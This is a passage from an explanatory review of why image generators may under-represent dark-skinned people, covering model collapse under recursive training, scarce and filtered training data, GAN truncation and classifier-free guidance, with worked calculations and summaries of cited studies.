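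The factor of 0.8 is only an illustration. The calculation shows that a modest preference would be enough, but not that people or filters have one. A filter that favoured dark skin would raise its share just as steadily.

Selection can also remove dark-skinned people without treating skin tone as a criterion, if it favours typical images. Alemohammad and colleagues describe this kind of selection with a number λ, which is 1 when a model's output is left as it is and falls towards 0 as the output concentrates on the most typical images. For a bell curve, λ multiplies the variance of the samples. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, state the result as a simple rule:

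expected variance in the next round = λ · current variance.

In a simulated loop with 10,000 samples per round and a selection factor of 0.9, the variance collapsed rapidly. A factor of 0.9 per round should reduce the variance to 35% of its original value in ten rounds. Without selection, 10,000 samples per round would preserve about 99.9% of it over the same period.

We can apply the rule to skin lightness (L*) with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 12, roughly as in FFHQ. With λ = 0.7, five rounds reduce the standard deviation to 4.9. The mean stays at 65, but the share of faces with an L* below 60 falls from 34% to 15%, and the share below 41 falls from 2.3% to less than one in a million. The lightest faces disappear too. A narrower range can therefore reduce the share of dark skin without changing the average skin tone, because the average in this dataset is lighter than the cut-off.

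### Experiments with faces

Alemohammad and colleagues tested these ideas on real image generators. For faces, they used StyleGAN2, a GAN that takes no prompt. They trained the first model on all 70,000 FFHQ portraits at a reduced size, trained every later model from scratch, and compared three kinds of loop.

| Loop | Training data after the first round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Only images from earlier models | Variety falls; realism falls too, unless selection protects it |
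| Synthetic augmentation | The original real images plus generated ones | The same losses, but slower |
| Fresh data | New real images plus generated ones | Quality and variety hold steady if there is enough new data |

They ran the fresh-data loop on handwritten digits and simple mathematical distributions, not on faces.

In the fully synthetic loop, each new face model learned from 70,000 images generated by the previous one. Without selection, precision (the measure of realism) and recall (the measure of variety) both fell steadily over five rounds, and the faces developed a cross-hatched pattern that grew stronger each round. When λ was set to 0.7 using StyleGAN2's truncation setting, which makes the generated faces cleaner and more typical, precision rose but recall fell faster than it had without selection. The scores were published as curves, so the direction of the changes is clearer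 than their exact size.

The experiment with λ = 0.7 is the better evidence for a loss of variety, because with selection the faces stayed realistic but still covered less of the real collection. In the experiment without selection, cross-hatching may have caused some of the fall in recall, since it could move generated faces away from real ones even if the same kinds of people were still there. Neither experiment measured skin tone. When a group disappears, recall falls by no more than that group's share, so a large drop means that the model lost much more than one small group, but it doesn't show which kinds of people were lost.

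In the augmentation loop for faces, all 70,000 real portraits stayed in the training set while the pool of generated images grew by 70,000 each round. By the sixth round, the real portraits made up a sixth of the data. Precision and recall still fell, though more slowly than in the fully synthetic loop.

The same study's experiments with handwritten digits more clearly distinguish a group's share of the data from the variety within it. The researchers told a diffusion model which digit to draw, so every digit stayed in the data. In a fully synthetic loop without selection, the digits had merged into an illegible cluster by the tenth round. With selection at λ = 0.8, they remained legible, but the output shrank towards a single version of each digit, and recall fell to zero. If prompts named a racial group, a text-to-image model could likewise preserve that group's share of the images while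 making its members look more and more alike.

Another test without selection agrees with the slow rates that Suresh and colleagues calculated. Alemohammad and colleagues started with data in 25 separate clusters and repeatedly refitted a model to its own samples. The model lost clusters gradually, over as many as 2,000 rounds. The face models degraded within five rounds, so errors other than sampling chance probably contributed to their decline.

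### Variance loss in diffusion models

One such error can come from the network's design. Cui, Pehlevan and Lu (2025) analysed a diffusion model simple enough to describe exactly with mathematics in *A solvable model of learning generative diffusion*. They trained it on artificial data that varied in the same way as images of handwritten sevens, and the model's output varied markedly less than the data. When they trained a second model on that output, the variance shrank again and the images lost all meaningful structure.

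In this model, a single number b determines how much of the noisy input the network passes directly to its output. A higher b gives a wider spread of images. With the settings of the experiment, b approaches

b = 2Λ/(1 + Λ)

after long training, where Λ is the variance of the data averaged over all directions. Images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so Λ tends to be small. If Λ is 1, b is also 1, but if Λ is 0.1, b is only 0.18. The network has to use the same b in every direction, and a value that suits the many directions with little variation is too low for the few in which images differ most.

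This is an example of what Shumailov and colleagues call expressivity error. They note that, without other errors, it should cause loss only in the first round, because a second model of the same design could match the first one's output exactly. Here the second model doesn't match that output exactly, so the loss recurs. A larger dataset wouldn't solve the problem, although Cui and colleagues suggest that fixing b at a higher value might. Their network has only two layers and is far simpler than those in real image generators, so the size of the effect may be very different in practice.

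### Repeated fine-tuning

*Model Collapse in the Self-Consuming Chain of Diffusion Finetuning* (Yoon, Hu and colleagues, 2024) examines a loop that could easily occur among hobbyists. Many users fine-tune a public model, training it further on a small collection of images in a style they want, and then post the images it generates online. Other users may then fine-tune their own models on those images.

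The researchers began with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and four small datasets: Pokémon pictures, illustrations, butterfly photographs and about 1,000 celebrity portraits from CelebA. In each of six rounds, they fine-tuned the original weights on the images from the previous round and generated one new image for every caption. The images began to deteriorate in the third round and soon became unrecognisable. Recall fell significantly in all the experiments.

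The loss is more surprising here than in the StyleGAN2 loop, because every round restarted from a model that had already learned something about rare kinds of image from a vast web collection. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of generated images was still enough to reduce variety in the output. The captions also stayed the same. If they mentioned a group, this would help the group keep its share, but it would do little to preserve differences within the group.

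Yoon and colleagues varied a dozen factors, including the learning rate, the length of the captions and the number of images. The guidance scale had the greatest effect. At 7.5, a common choice, the images became oversaturated and filled with repeated patterns, and at 1.0 they became blurred. The best values were about 1.5 for the photographs and 2.5 for the drawings. Even when 90% of each round's images were real, the FID (higher is worse) doubled over the six rounds.

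To explain these results, they compare the loop to evolution. Chance loss corresponds to genetic drift, in which a gene variant can disappear from a small population by luck. The guidance scale corresponds to selection. They model a measurable feature of the images as the sum of an inherited part, which passes from one round to the next, and a random part with variance σ_E², which is new each time. If selection keeps the images from one end of the range,

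change in the average per round = c₁c₂σ_E / √(1 − c₂)

variance in the long run = σ_E² / (1 − c₂),

where c₁ is how far selection shifts the average, in standard deviations, and c₂ is the fraction of the variance that remains after selection. The average keeps moving in the same direction, but the variance settles at a positive value because every round adds new randomness.

This differs from the earlier bell-curve models, in which the variance goes to zero. Yoon and colleagues applied their model to the amount of fine detail in the images, not to skin tone. They found that a guidance scale of 7.5 behaved like keeping only the 5% of images with the most detail, while a scale of 1.0 behaved like keeping the 30% with the least. If skin tone followed the same pattern and selection favoured lighter skin, the average would become lighter each round and the share of dark skin would fall, though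 some range would remain.

They also propose a remedy, ReDiFine, which randomly leaves out the caption 20% of the time during fine-tuning. During generation, it starts with a guidance scale of 7.5 and lowers it as the image takes shape. This slowed the degradation about as well as the best fixed guidance scale on each dataset, without a search for that value. The remedy's success suggests that recursive training amplifies a loss that the sampling settings cause, and to that extent the two are parts of the same explanation.

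### Filters that reject rare images

A filter meant to remove bad images before the next round of training can also remove rare but valid ones. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) show how in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*. They consider organisations such as hospitals and banks, which can't pool their data and so judge generated samples against their own narrow collections. A rare image looks unlike anything in such a collection, so the filter can reject it as an error.

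Their mathematical model is a bell curve in many dimensions. Each round, it generates candidates, keeps the fixed fraction closest to a target, adds them to the samples from all earlier rounds, and refits the curve to the combined set. Without the filter, keeping the old samples prevents chance from causing collapse. With 200 samples per round, the expected variance would settle at about 99% of its original value. With the filter, the average moves to the target and the variance falls to zero even though the old samples are kept, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

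To test this on images, they trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They used a filter that keeps the images closest to the average of a reference set, which contained only pictures of aeroplanes. The other nine classes' share of the training data fell rapidly. This is an extreme case, since the reference set contained nothing from those classes, but it shows that a filter can reduce a group's share simply because the group is missing from the reference set.

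Qiao and colleagues cite a 2026 position paper by Jarvis and colleagues to connect the result to marginalised groups. According to that paper, speakers of languages with little training data, and marginalised communities more generally, are often in the thinly covered parts of a distribution and may therefore experience collapse earlier and more severely than others. The argument fits the mathematics of both chance and selection, but it assumes that a group's images are rare in the data or unlike the reference. If the reference set contained plenty of dark-skinned faces, a filter of this kind would not reject such faces for being unlike the reference.

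The results for faces differ from those for aeroplanes. Using skewed reference sets, Qiao and colleagues compared filtered loops with loops that chose images at random, measuring recall after ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, recall was 0.48 with random selection and 0.35 with the filter that keeps the images closest to the average. On CelebA portraits, the same filter raised recall from 0.28 to 0.46, and two other standard filters reached 0.48 and 0.51. They suggest that faces share so much structure that even a biased reference helps to preserve their basic features. The experiment did not measure the range of skin tones, and a filter that keeps faces looking like faces could raise recall whether or not it preserved that range.

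## The case that scarce and filtered training data are to blame

A model can lose rare groups without training on generated images. If dark-skinned people make up 10% of a photo collection, a model trained on it once has far fewer examples of them to learn from than of light-skinned people. Developers often filter the collection first, which may leave even fewer. On this view, recursive training only adds to a loss already present after one round, and the remedy is more and better photographs.

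The position combines three claims about what a model may do when, for example, 10% of its training images show dark skin. It may copy the skew and show dark skin in 10% of its output. It may exaggerate the skew and show dark skin in 5%. Or it may keep the share at 10% but render dark-skinned people badly, with blurred features or faces that look alike. Copying explains why the output differs from the population, but only exaggeration pushes a group's share below its share of the training data. Poor quality can narrow the range of skin tones and can later reduce the share if people discard the bad images.

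### Do GANs exaggerate the skew?

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, concluded that GANs exaggerate the skew in their training data. They collected headshots of engineering professors at American universities and used them to train DCGAN, a simple and popular GAN, and ProGAN, a more advanced one. Maluleke and colleagues ran a similar test with StyleGAN2-ADA, a later GAN designed for small datasets, but found that it preserved the racial makeup of its training data.

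| | Jain and colleagues | Maluleke and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training photographs | 17,245 professors | FFHQ, and three sets of 12,000 faces that were 20%, 50% or 80% Black and otherwise white |
| Labels from crowd workers | White, non-white, can't tell | Black, white, neither, can't determine |
| Generated images labelled | 150 per GAN | 1,000 per model |
| Minority share in the data | 24% non-white | 4% Black in FFHQ, 20% in the smallest case of the other three |
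| Minority share in the output | 1.33% (DCGAN), 11.33% (ProGAN) | Statistically indistinguishable from the data |

Jain and colleagues also examined gender. Faces with mostly feminine features made up 20% of the real photographs but only 6.67% of DCGAN's output, while ProGAN showed no clear loss. The researchers attribute the losses to mode collapse. The generator seldom produces a rare kind of face, so it gets little feedback from the discriminator on how to draw one.

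The paper's comparison has a weak baseline. Judging by the published p-values, the 24% figure comes from only 50 real photographs, 12 of which workers labelled non-white, so the true share could plausibly be from about 14% to 37%. DCGAN's result, two non-white faces out of 150, is far below this range. ProGAN's result, 17 out of 150, is less conclusive. The paper reports a p-value of about 0.001 for ProGAN, but the same test on these counts gives about 0.014.

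The design of the GANs probably explains much of the disagreement. In the earlier study, the more advanced GAN lost about half of the non-white share, and the simpler one lost nearly all of it. A more skewed dataset can't be the reason, since Maluleke and colleagues included a group with a share of only 4%.

The labels may also have contributed. Jain and colleagues used images of 64 by 64 pixels, and a worker who sees a blurred face with medium skin may choose "white" or "can't tell". Poor image quality would then look like a fall in the non-white share. Maluleke and colleagues compared only the faces labelled Black or white, which workers identify most consistently, so their test can't show whether the model lost people who are neither. It could also miss a small loss among Black faces, because with 1,000 images a fall from 4% to 3% is within the margin of error.

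Neither study measured skin tone as a colour. The closest evidence comes from another experiment by Jain and colleagues, which used CycleGAN, a network that converts one kind of picture into another, to make celebrity portraits look like the professors. CycleGAN lightened the skin of non-white celebrities, but the paper gives only examples of this, not measurements.

### Truncation

StyleGAN2-ADA preserved racial shares only while Maluleke and colleagues left its output untouched. Many people who use such models apply truncation to get cleaner faces. StyleGAN first converts its random numbers into a second list of numbers, w, that describes the face to be drawn. Truncation moves w towards its average, w̄:

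w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄).

Truncation has no effect at γ = 1, and at γ = 0 the model generates the same average face every time. When the model was trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% at γ = 1 to 0% at γ = 0.5. When the training dataset was 80% Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces. Truncation increases the share of whichever group is in the majority, so the imbalance in the dataset determines which group's faces disappear.

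Truncation should narrow the range of skin tones as well. If skin lightness changed in proportion to w, a γ of 0.5 would halve its standard deviation. In FFHQ, that would reduce the share of faces with an L* below 60 from 34% to about 20%, with no second round of training. Maluleke and colleagues recommend balanced datasets to remedy the racial imbalance, but balance would not preserve the range of skin tones, because strong truncation moves all faces toward the same average.

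People still have an incentive to use the setting, because workers asked to pick the more realistic of two images chose the one with γ = 0.5 over the untruncated one 58.7% of the time.

### Copying by diffusion models

Face generators of the diffusion type also seem to copy their data fairly closely when they take no prompt. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, trained several on CelebA, whose portraits come with labels for 40 attributes. They generated 10,000 images, labelled them with a classifier, and computed

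shift = |share in generated images − share in real images|

for each attribute. They used the same classifier on both sets so that its errors would partly cancel.

The average shift was as low as 0.71 percentage points for clear-cut attributes such as hats and glasses. This group includes pale skin, the only label for skin tone. For attributes that are a matter of degree, such as a big nose or looking young, the average was at least 3.25 points. BigGAN, a large GAN, and a smaller diffusion model both had bigger shifts than the best diffusion model, though BigGAN's images scored about as well as the best model's on a general measure of quality. How much the shares are distorted therefore depends on the model and its size, and a model with a good quality score can still distort them.

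These averages don't show whether uncommon attributes became rarer, because the formula ignores direction. A shift of 0.71 percentage points is also small for a group that makes up a third of the data, but it would be most of a group that makes up 1%.

The classifier's cut-off also affects the result. If many images lie close to it, a slight change in the images moves many of them across. For example, if the skin in every FFHQ face became one L* point darker, about 3% of all faces would cross a cut-off of 60, but only about 0.5% would cross a cut-off of 41.

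Text-to-image models are harder to compare with their data, because researchers must first decide which training images match a prompt. Zhang and colleagues describe two comparisons of Stable Diffusion with LAION-5B that reached different conclusions. One found that the model amplified bias in some cases. The other attributed the difference between the model's output and its data mainly to a mismatch between captions and prompts. For example, a caption might read "a woman engineer at work" while a user types only "engineer", which makes images with such captions a poor baseline for the shorter prompt. Both comparisons dealt mainly with gender in different occupations.

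The largest test of copying also concerns gender. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "client". Researchers calculated how often the dataset's images captioned with each word showed women, then generated 100 pictures per word with Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4. A straight line fitted to the dataset's figures accounted for about 64% of the variation in the models' gender balance across words.

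The result links the output to the data, but it doesn't settle whether the models copy the data's imbalances or exaggerate them. If a model turned every small majority into a large one, the points could still lie close to a line, but the line would be steeper. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with non-white people. White people make up about 28% of everyone detected in the dataset, including those whose race is unclear. There are about four times as many of them as Black people, the next largest group.

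### Lower quality for rare groups

Jain and colleagues took disagreement among workers as a sign of poor image quality. When they required more workers to agree on a label, the proportion of DCGAN's faces that counted as non-white or feminine fell. The proportion of non-white faces also fell for ProGAN, but the proportion of feminine faces did not. Workers may also disagree about a sharp picture of a person with medium skin, so this is only indirect evidence.

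To measure quality more directly, Maluleke and colleagues showed workers pairs of faces, asked which was more likely to be fake, and used 54,000 answers to rank 3,000 generated images. Of the ten highest-ranked white faces, 71% came from the model trained on mostly white faces and none from the model trained on mostly Black faces, after a correction for how many white faces each model produced. Of the ten highest-ranked Black faces, 49% came from the model trained on mostly Black faces.

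The advantage had nearly vanished by the top 500. Over the whole ranking, white faces looked better when they were the majority in the training data, while the quality of Black faces stayed about the same.

White faces also ranked above Black faces overall, but the generators may not be the cause. In a separate test with real photographs, workers preferred the white person's picture in 55.2% of pairs, with a margin of error of 2.3 points. The photographs of Black people may have been worse, or the workers may have been biased. Either way, anyone who uses such ratings to select images would slightly favour white faces even if the generator drew everyone equally well.

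*Are generative models fair?*, a 2025 study of medical photographs, tested whether balanced data would remove the difference in quality between skin tones. It used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds it. The photographs came from Fitzpatrick17k, a collection of about 16,600 pictures of skin conditions labelled by Fitzpatrick skin type.

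1. The researchers set aside 500 pictures of light skin (types I and II) and 500 of dark skin (types V and VI) for testing.
2. From the rest they drew three training sets of 1,668 pictures: one all light, one all dark and one half and half.
3. They trained a network on each set and measured how far its rebuilt test images differed from the originals, pixel by pixel.
4. They repeated the whole procedure ten times.

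The network's error on each skin tone fell as that tone's share of the training data rose, which is consistent with the scarcity argument. But the network still reconstructed light skin better when it was trained on equal numbers of images of each. When separate networks were each trained and tested on a single skin tone, the one for dark skin did slightly worse than the one for light skin.

This suggests that the number of pictures alone doesn't explain the difference, but it doesn't show that dark skin is inherently harder to generate. The light-skinned examples in the paper have sharply outlined lesions, while the dark-skinned ones have diffuse rashes with more texture. The mix of diseases also differed substantially between the groups, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of skin tone. The "balanced" set may also have contained fewer distinct pictures of dark skin,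 since the researchers describe sampling with replacement and had only 1,668 dark pictures, against 7,255 light ones. The experiment tested how well a model rebuilds a given photograph, so it doesn't measure how often a generator would produce dark skin when creating a new one.

### Learning from 20 or 50 pictures

Scarcity can mean a small share of a large dataset or a small number of pictures. A group that makes up 0.1% of a billion images still has a million. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, studied the second kind of scarcity, using cats instead of people. They reduced three breeds in a collection of pet photographs to 20 training images each and five others to 50. For each breed, they trained FastGAN, a GAN intended for small datasets, and separately fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains a small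 add-on.

The table gives the average FID (lower is better) for the breeds in each group, calculated from the published scores.

| Training images per breed | FastGAN | Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 290 | 98 |
| 50 | 200 | 95 |

With 20 training images, FastGAN's pictures formed two or three tight clusters away from the real photographs, which Gupta and Brown interpret as mode collapse. The clustering was weaker with 50. Stable Diffusion's pictures overlapped broadly with the real ones at both sizes. FID is unreliable with so few real images, and the 20-image and 50-image groups contained different breeds, so the gap in FID between the two models is better evidence than either model's difference between the two groups.

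Gupta and Brown also added 500 generated images per breed to the training data of a program that identifies breeds. Without the generated images, the program was 12.8 points less accurate on the eight reduced breeds than on the others. FastGAN's images widened the gap to 15.4 points. Stable Diffusion's narrowed it to 11.1, but with only three runs, that improvement could be due to chance. Gupta and Brown suggest that GAN images become harmful at some point between 20 and 50 training pictures, but they call this a hypothesis because they tried only those two sizes.

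Stable Diffusion had a large advantage in this test because it had already learned from a huge web collection that contains many cats, whereas FastGAN was trained from scratch. The results therefore don't separate the effect of the model's design from that of earlier training. They do show that a group can be scarce in one dataset without being scarce in all the data a model has learned from. Since each breed had its own generator, the experiment also can't show whether a rare breed would lose its share of the outputs when a single model learns all the breeds.

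Images of dark-skinned faces are rarely this scarce, but images of a particular disease on dark skin can be. In a selection from Fitzpatrick17k, *FairSkin (2024)* reports 302 pictures of basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, on Caucasian skin and 12 on African skin. For allergic contact dermatitis, the numbers are 295 and 25. A GAN trained from scratch on the smaller groups could well fail as FastGAN did.

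### Safety filters

Before training, developers commonly remove violent and sexual images, images that don't match their captions, and images that a program rates as unattractive. Each of these filters can remove images of one group more often than images of another, even though none selects by skin tone or gender.

OpenAI described such an effect in 2022, in *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*. The company had trained classifiers to detect violent and sexual images and set them to catch nearly all of them, even though this caused many false alarms. The classifiers removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images were harmless. To test the effect of this filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier text-to-image model, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered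 model drew almost only men.

The change in captions was smaller. The filter reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses. That drop alone is too small to explain the pictures of chief executives. The filter may have removed images of women unevenly across topics, or the model may have amplified the change. OpenAI published no counts for the prompt, so the size of the effect is unknown.

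The company's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. A classifier estimated, for each image, how likely it was to come from the unfiltered set instead of the filtered one, and the weight was

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with a probability of 0.8 gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. After weighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. This weighting can restore a group's share of the data, but it repeats the images the filter kept and can't restore the variety among the images it removed. If a filter removed most pictures of very dark skin, the remaining few would count for more, but their range would still be narrow.

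OpenAI's evidence concerns gender, and the company reported no similar test for skin tone. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that OpenAI loosened the broad filters for its next model, partly to reduce the bias against generating women. By default, DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, female and young. Looser filters may have helped with gender but evidently did not remove the preference for white faces.

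### Filters for matching captions

Another common filter uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned images, to compare each picture with its caption. CLIP converts both into lists of numbers, and the filter keeps the pair if the lists are similar enough. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) applied this filter to 12.8 million pairs from the web and kept the best-matching 30%. They then ran face-analysis software on a sample of about 11,000 single-face images.

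Images of men outnumbered images of women by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% afterwards, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The filter also favoured English captions and websites from Western countries, which could indirectly reduce the share of images showing dark skin if it removed many pictures from Africa and South Asia.

The direct evidence on race does not support the idea that this filter removes Black people in particular. Hong and colleagues grouped the same faces by their similarity to photographs of people who had stated their race. Images in the Black group passed the filter most often, followed by those in the Latino, white and Asian groups. However, the method used CLIP both to filter the images and to group them, so its errors in the two steps may be related.

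The CLIP filter multiplied the odds of a face being a woman's by about 0.87, and OpenAI's safety filter multiplied the ratio of "woman" to "man" in captions by about 0.91. Applied together, these factors would reduce a group's share from 10% to about 8%. A reduction of this size matters, but it couldn't make the group nearly disappear from the output of a model that copies its data faithfully. Neither study shows that its filter has a similar effect on images of dark skin.

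### Filters for attractiveness

Early versions of Stable Diffusion learned from images that had passed the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a program that estimates how highly people would rate a picture's looks. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, traced the ratings behind it mainly to English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. They then examined 1.2 billion images with a score of at least 4.5 and compared their captions with those of the roughly 625,000 that scored 6.5 or more. For each word they computed the pointwise mutual information,

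PMI = log [P(word and high score) / (P(word) · P(high score))],

which is positive if the word is more common among high-scoring images than chance would predict.

Captions that mention women were over-represented among the high scorers, and captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were under-represented. Captions with words for African and Asian people were better represented than those with "Caucasian", "European" or words for Latino people. People seldom mention that someone is white, so captions with "Caucasian" are an unusual sample of pictures of white people, and the difference doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor prefers darker skin. Some counts are also tiny, with only 26 high-scoring images for the Latino terms. Every image in the comparison had already scored at least 4.5, so it can't show whom that first cut removed.

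The predictor's cultural bias is clearer in art. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, 483 of 2,289 European paintings scored at least 6, but none of the 6,191 works from Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania did. Part of the difference probably comes from the predictor scoring realistic, flat pictures higher than sculptures and other objects. Developers can also train a generator to produce images that score highly on such a predictor, which could affect its output much more than a single round of filtering.

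## The case that sampling methods suppress rare images

A model can learn exactly how often dark skin appears in its training images and still generate it less often, because its output also depends on the sampling method, the procedure that turns random noise into an image. This method determines how many denoising steps the model takes and how strongly the prompt steers them, and it may include choosing among several results. On this view, the network has learned to produce rare images, but common sampling settings make them less likely to appear, much as truncation does in a GAN.

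If sampling methods suppress rare images, changing a sampling setting should change who appears in the pictures, even when the training data and the network stay the same. Researchers have tested this by varying the settings of a fixed model, but most of these experiments measured gender, and very few measured skin tone.

### Classifier-free guidance

The guidance scale is part of a technique that *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) introduced. An earlier technique needed a separate image classifier to steer the model towards the prompt, but this one needs only the diffusion model.

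1. During training, the program replaces a random fraction of the captions with an empty one. The same network therefore learns to remove noise both with a prompt and without.
2. At each step of generation, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt c and once with the empty prompt ∅.
3. The sampler multiplies the difference between the two predictions by the guidance scale λ and adds it to the prediction without a prompt:

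ε_guided = ε(x_t, ∅) + λ · [ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t, ∅)]

4. It removes a little of this noise and repeats the process at the next step.

With λ = 0, the prompt has no effect. With λ = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary prediction for the prompt, and *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) explains that a perfect network would then reproduce the distribution of images for that prompt. Above 1, the sampler exaggerates the difference between having the prompt and having none, which makes the images match the prompt better but reduces their variety. Some papers use 0 for the setting called 1 here.

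Most people use guidance scales far above 1. The defaults are 7.5 for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 7.0 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 4.0 for Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2, according to *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026).

The effect on the finished images is easiest to see in terms of probabilities. A noise prediction corresponds to the slope of the logarithm of a probability, so adding predictions amounts to multiplying probabilities. In the ideal case, the guided images follow

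p_guided(x | c) ∝ p(x) · [p(x | c) / p(x)]^λ.

The fraction in brackets is how common an image is with the prompt, divided by how common it is without the prompt. If the prompt makes an image more common, the fraction is above 1, and raising it to a high power makes the image much more common still. An image that the prompt makes less common can almost disappear, because its fraction is below 1 and shrinks when raised to the same power.

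### A worked example

Suppose 30% of the people a model draws without a prompt have dark skin, and for the prompt "a doctor" the share is 20%. To keep the calculation simple, assume that all images within each group fit the prompt equally well. The fraction is then 0.20/0.30 = 0.667 for dark skin and 0.80/0.70 = 1.143 for lighter skin. At a guidance scale of 3, the share of dark skin is

0.30 · 0.667³ / (0.30 · 0.667³ + 0.70 · 1.143³) = 0.089 / 1.134 = 7.8%.

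The table also includes the prompt "an athlete", for which the model is assumed to draw dark skin 40% of the time at λ = 1.

| Guidance scale | "a doctor" | "an athlete" | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 3 | 7.8% | 62% | 35% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 80% | 41% |
| 7.5 | 0.7% | 92% | 46% |

Guidance nearly removes dark-skinned people from images of doctors, but it turns them from a minority into a large majority in images of athletes. It pushes a group's share further in whichever direction the prompt moves it, regardless of the group's size. GAN truncation, by contrast, increased the share of whichever group was in the majority.

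The average in the last column rises, even though at a guidance scale of 7.5 almost all the images for each prompt show one group. Guidance can therefore strengthen the association between occupation and skin tone without making dark skin rarer overall.

### The effect on range

The formula can also narrow the range of skin tones when the average stays the same. Suppose skin lightness, L*, follows a bell curve with a mean of 65 both with the prompt and without it. Its standard deviation is σ₀ = 12 without a prompt and σ_c = 10 with it, perhaps because photographers mostly take pictures of doctors in bright clinics. The guided images then follow a bell curve with

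1/σ² = λ/σ_c² − (λ − 1)/σ₀².

The standard deviation falls from 10 to 7.9 at a scale of 3 and to 5.8 at a scale of 7.5. At 7.5, the share of faces with an L* below 60 drops from 31% to 19%, and the share below 41 drops from 0.8% to about one in 60,000. The lightest faces also disappear.

If the two standard deviations were equal and only the means differed, guidance would shift the average without changing the range. If a prompt widened the range slightly, guidance would widen it further. The idealised formula therefore implies that guidance exaggerates any narrowing the prompt already causes, but not that guidance always narrows the range of skin tones.

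### Where real samplers depart from the formula

Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, point out that the formula describes guidance only at a given noise level, and under an idealised reading of the network's predictions. At each level, the sampler follows the product of two noisy distributions, which differs from the distribution produced by adding noise to the ideal guided images. The steps at different noise levels therefore don't form one consistent process, and the shares among the finished images can differ from those in the formula. Errors in the network and the limited number of steps add to the discrepancy.

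Kim and colleagues prove that a certain condition keeps each group's share of the ideal distribution constant at every guidance scale. For the images a sampler actually produces, they prove this only in a simplified case based on bell curves.

Their analysis also shows what the worked example leaves out. Images within a group don't all fit the prompt equally well. If f is how well an image fits the prompt, then in the ideal distribution

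odds of dark skin = odds without a prompt × (average of f^λ for dark skin) / (average of f^λ for lighter skin).

Suppose 30% of images show dark-skinned people and all of these have an f of 1, while half of the other images have an f of 0.5 and half have 1.5. Both groups average 1, so at λ = 1 the prompt leaves the share of dark skin at 30%. At λ = 3, the average of f³ is 1 for dark skin and 1.75 for lighter skin, so the share falls to 20%. At λ = 7.5 it is 4%. A high scale favours the images that best fit the prompt, such as posed stock photographs with a white coat and stethoscope. If those show mainly light-skinned people, dark-skinned doctors can disappear even though the prompt alone did not make them rarer.

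Kim and colleagues' condition for constant shares is that f has the same distribution in every group. Equal averages are not enough.

### Experiments that vary the guidance scale

To separate the effect of guidance from other causes, Kim and colleagues split a group's total deviation from a target share into two parts:

total bias = (share at the chosen scale − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target share).

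Model bias is the difference between the training data and a model's output at a reference guidance scale, and guidance bias is the further change when the scale is raised. Suppose 22% of training images of doctors show dark skin, and a model generates dark skin in 20% of its images of doctors at a scale of 1 and in 8% at a scale of 3. With 1 as the reference scale, the model bias is −2 percentage points and the guidance bias is −12. Scarce training data could account for the 2-point drop but not the 12-point drop.

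They tested the mechanism on handwritten digits in two colours, where the correct proportions were known. The proportion of red images ranged from 20% for one digit to 80% for another, and half of all images were red. A diffusion model without guidance came within 2 percentage points of these proportions. As the guidance scale increased, the model's proportions moved further from the correct ones, and about two thirds of this shift occurred between the two lowest scales.

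A second test used the older technique, in which a separate classifier guides the diffusion model. The diffusion model stayed the same, but the classifier was trained on digits whose colour proportions were reversed. The amplification also reversed. This is good evidence that guidance itself determines the direction of the amplification, since the diffusion model's own majority colours had not changed.

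The researchers generated portraits of 33 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.2, using five guidance scales and 100 images per occupation and scale, and repeated this with three sets of random seeds. An automatic classifier labelled the portraits by gender. On FLUX.2, the gap between an occupation's highest and lowest share of women across the five scales averaged 15.9 percentage points. With 100 images per scale, chance alone would cause some of this gap. At each occupation's most skewed scale, the share of women was on average 44 points away from 50%, so the portraits of a typical occupation showed almost only men or almost only women.

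The direction of the shifts fits the idealised formula. As guidance increased on FLUX.2, occupations tended to lose women if the share of women at the lowest guidance scale was below about 63%, and to gain women if it was above. For Stable Diffusion 3 the threshold was 61%. An occupation with 55% women would therefore tend to lose women even though they were the majority. Kim and colleagues infer that both models draw more women than men when the prompt is empty. When they changed the empty prompt to shift it towards men, the thresholds moved to 50% and 52%.

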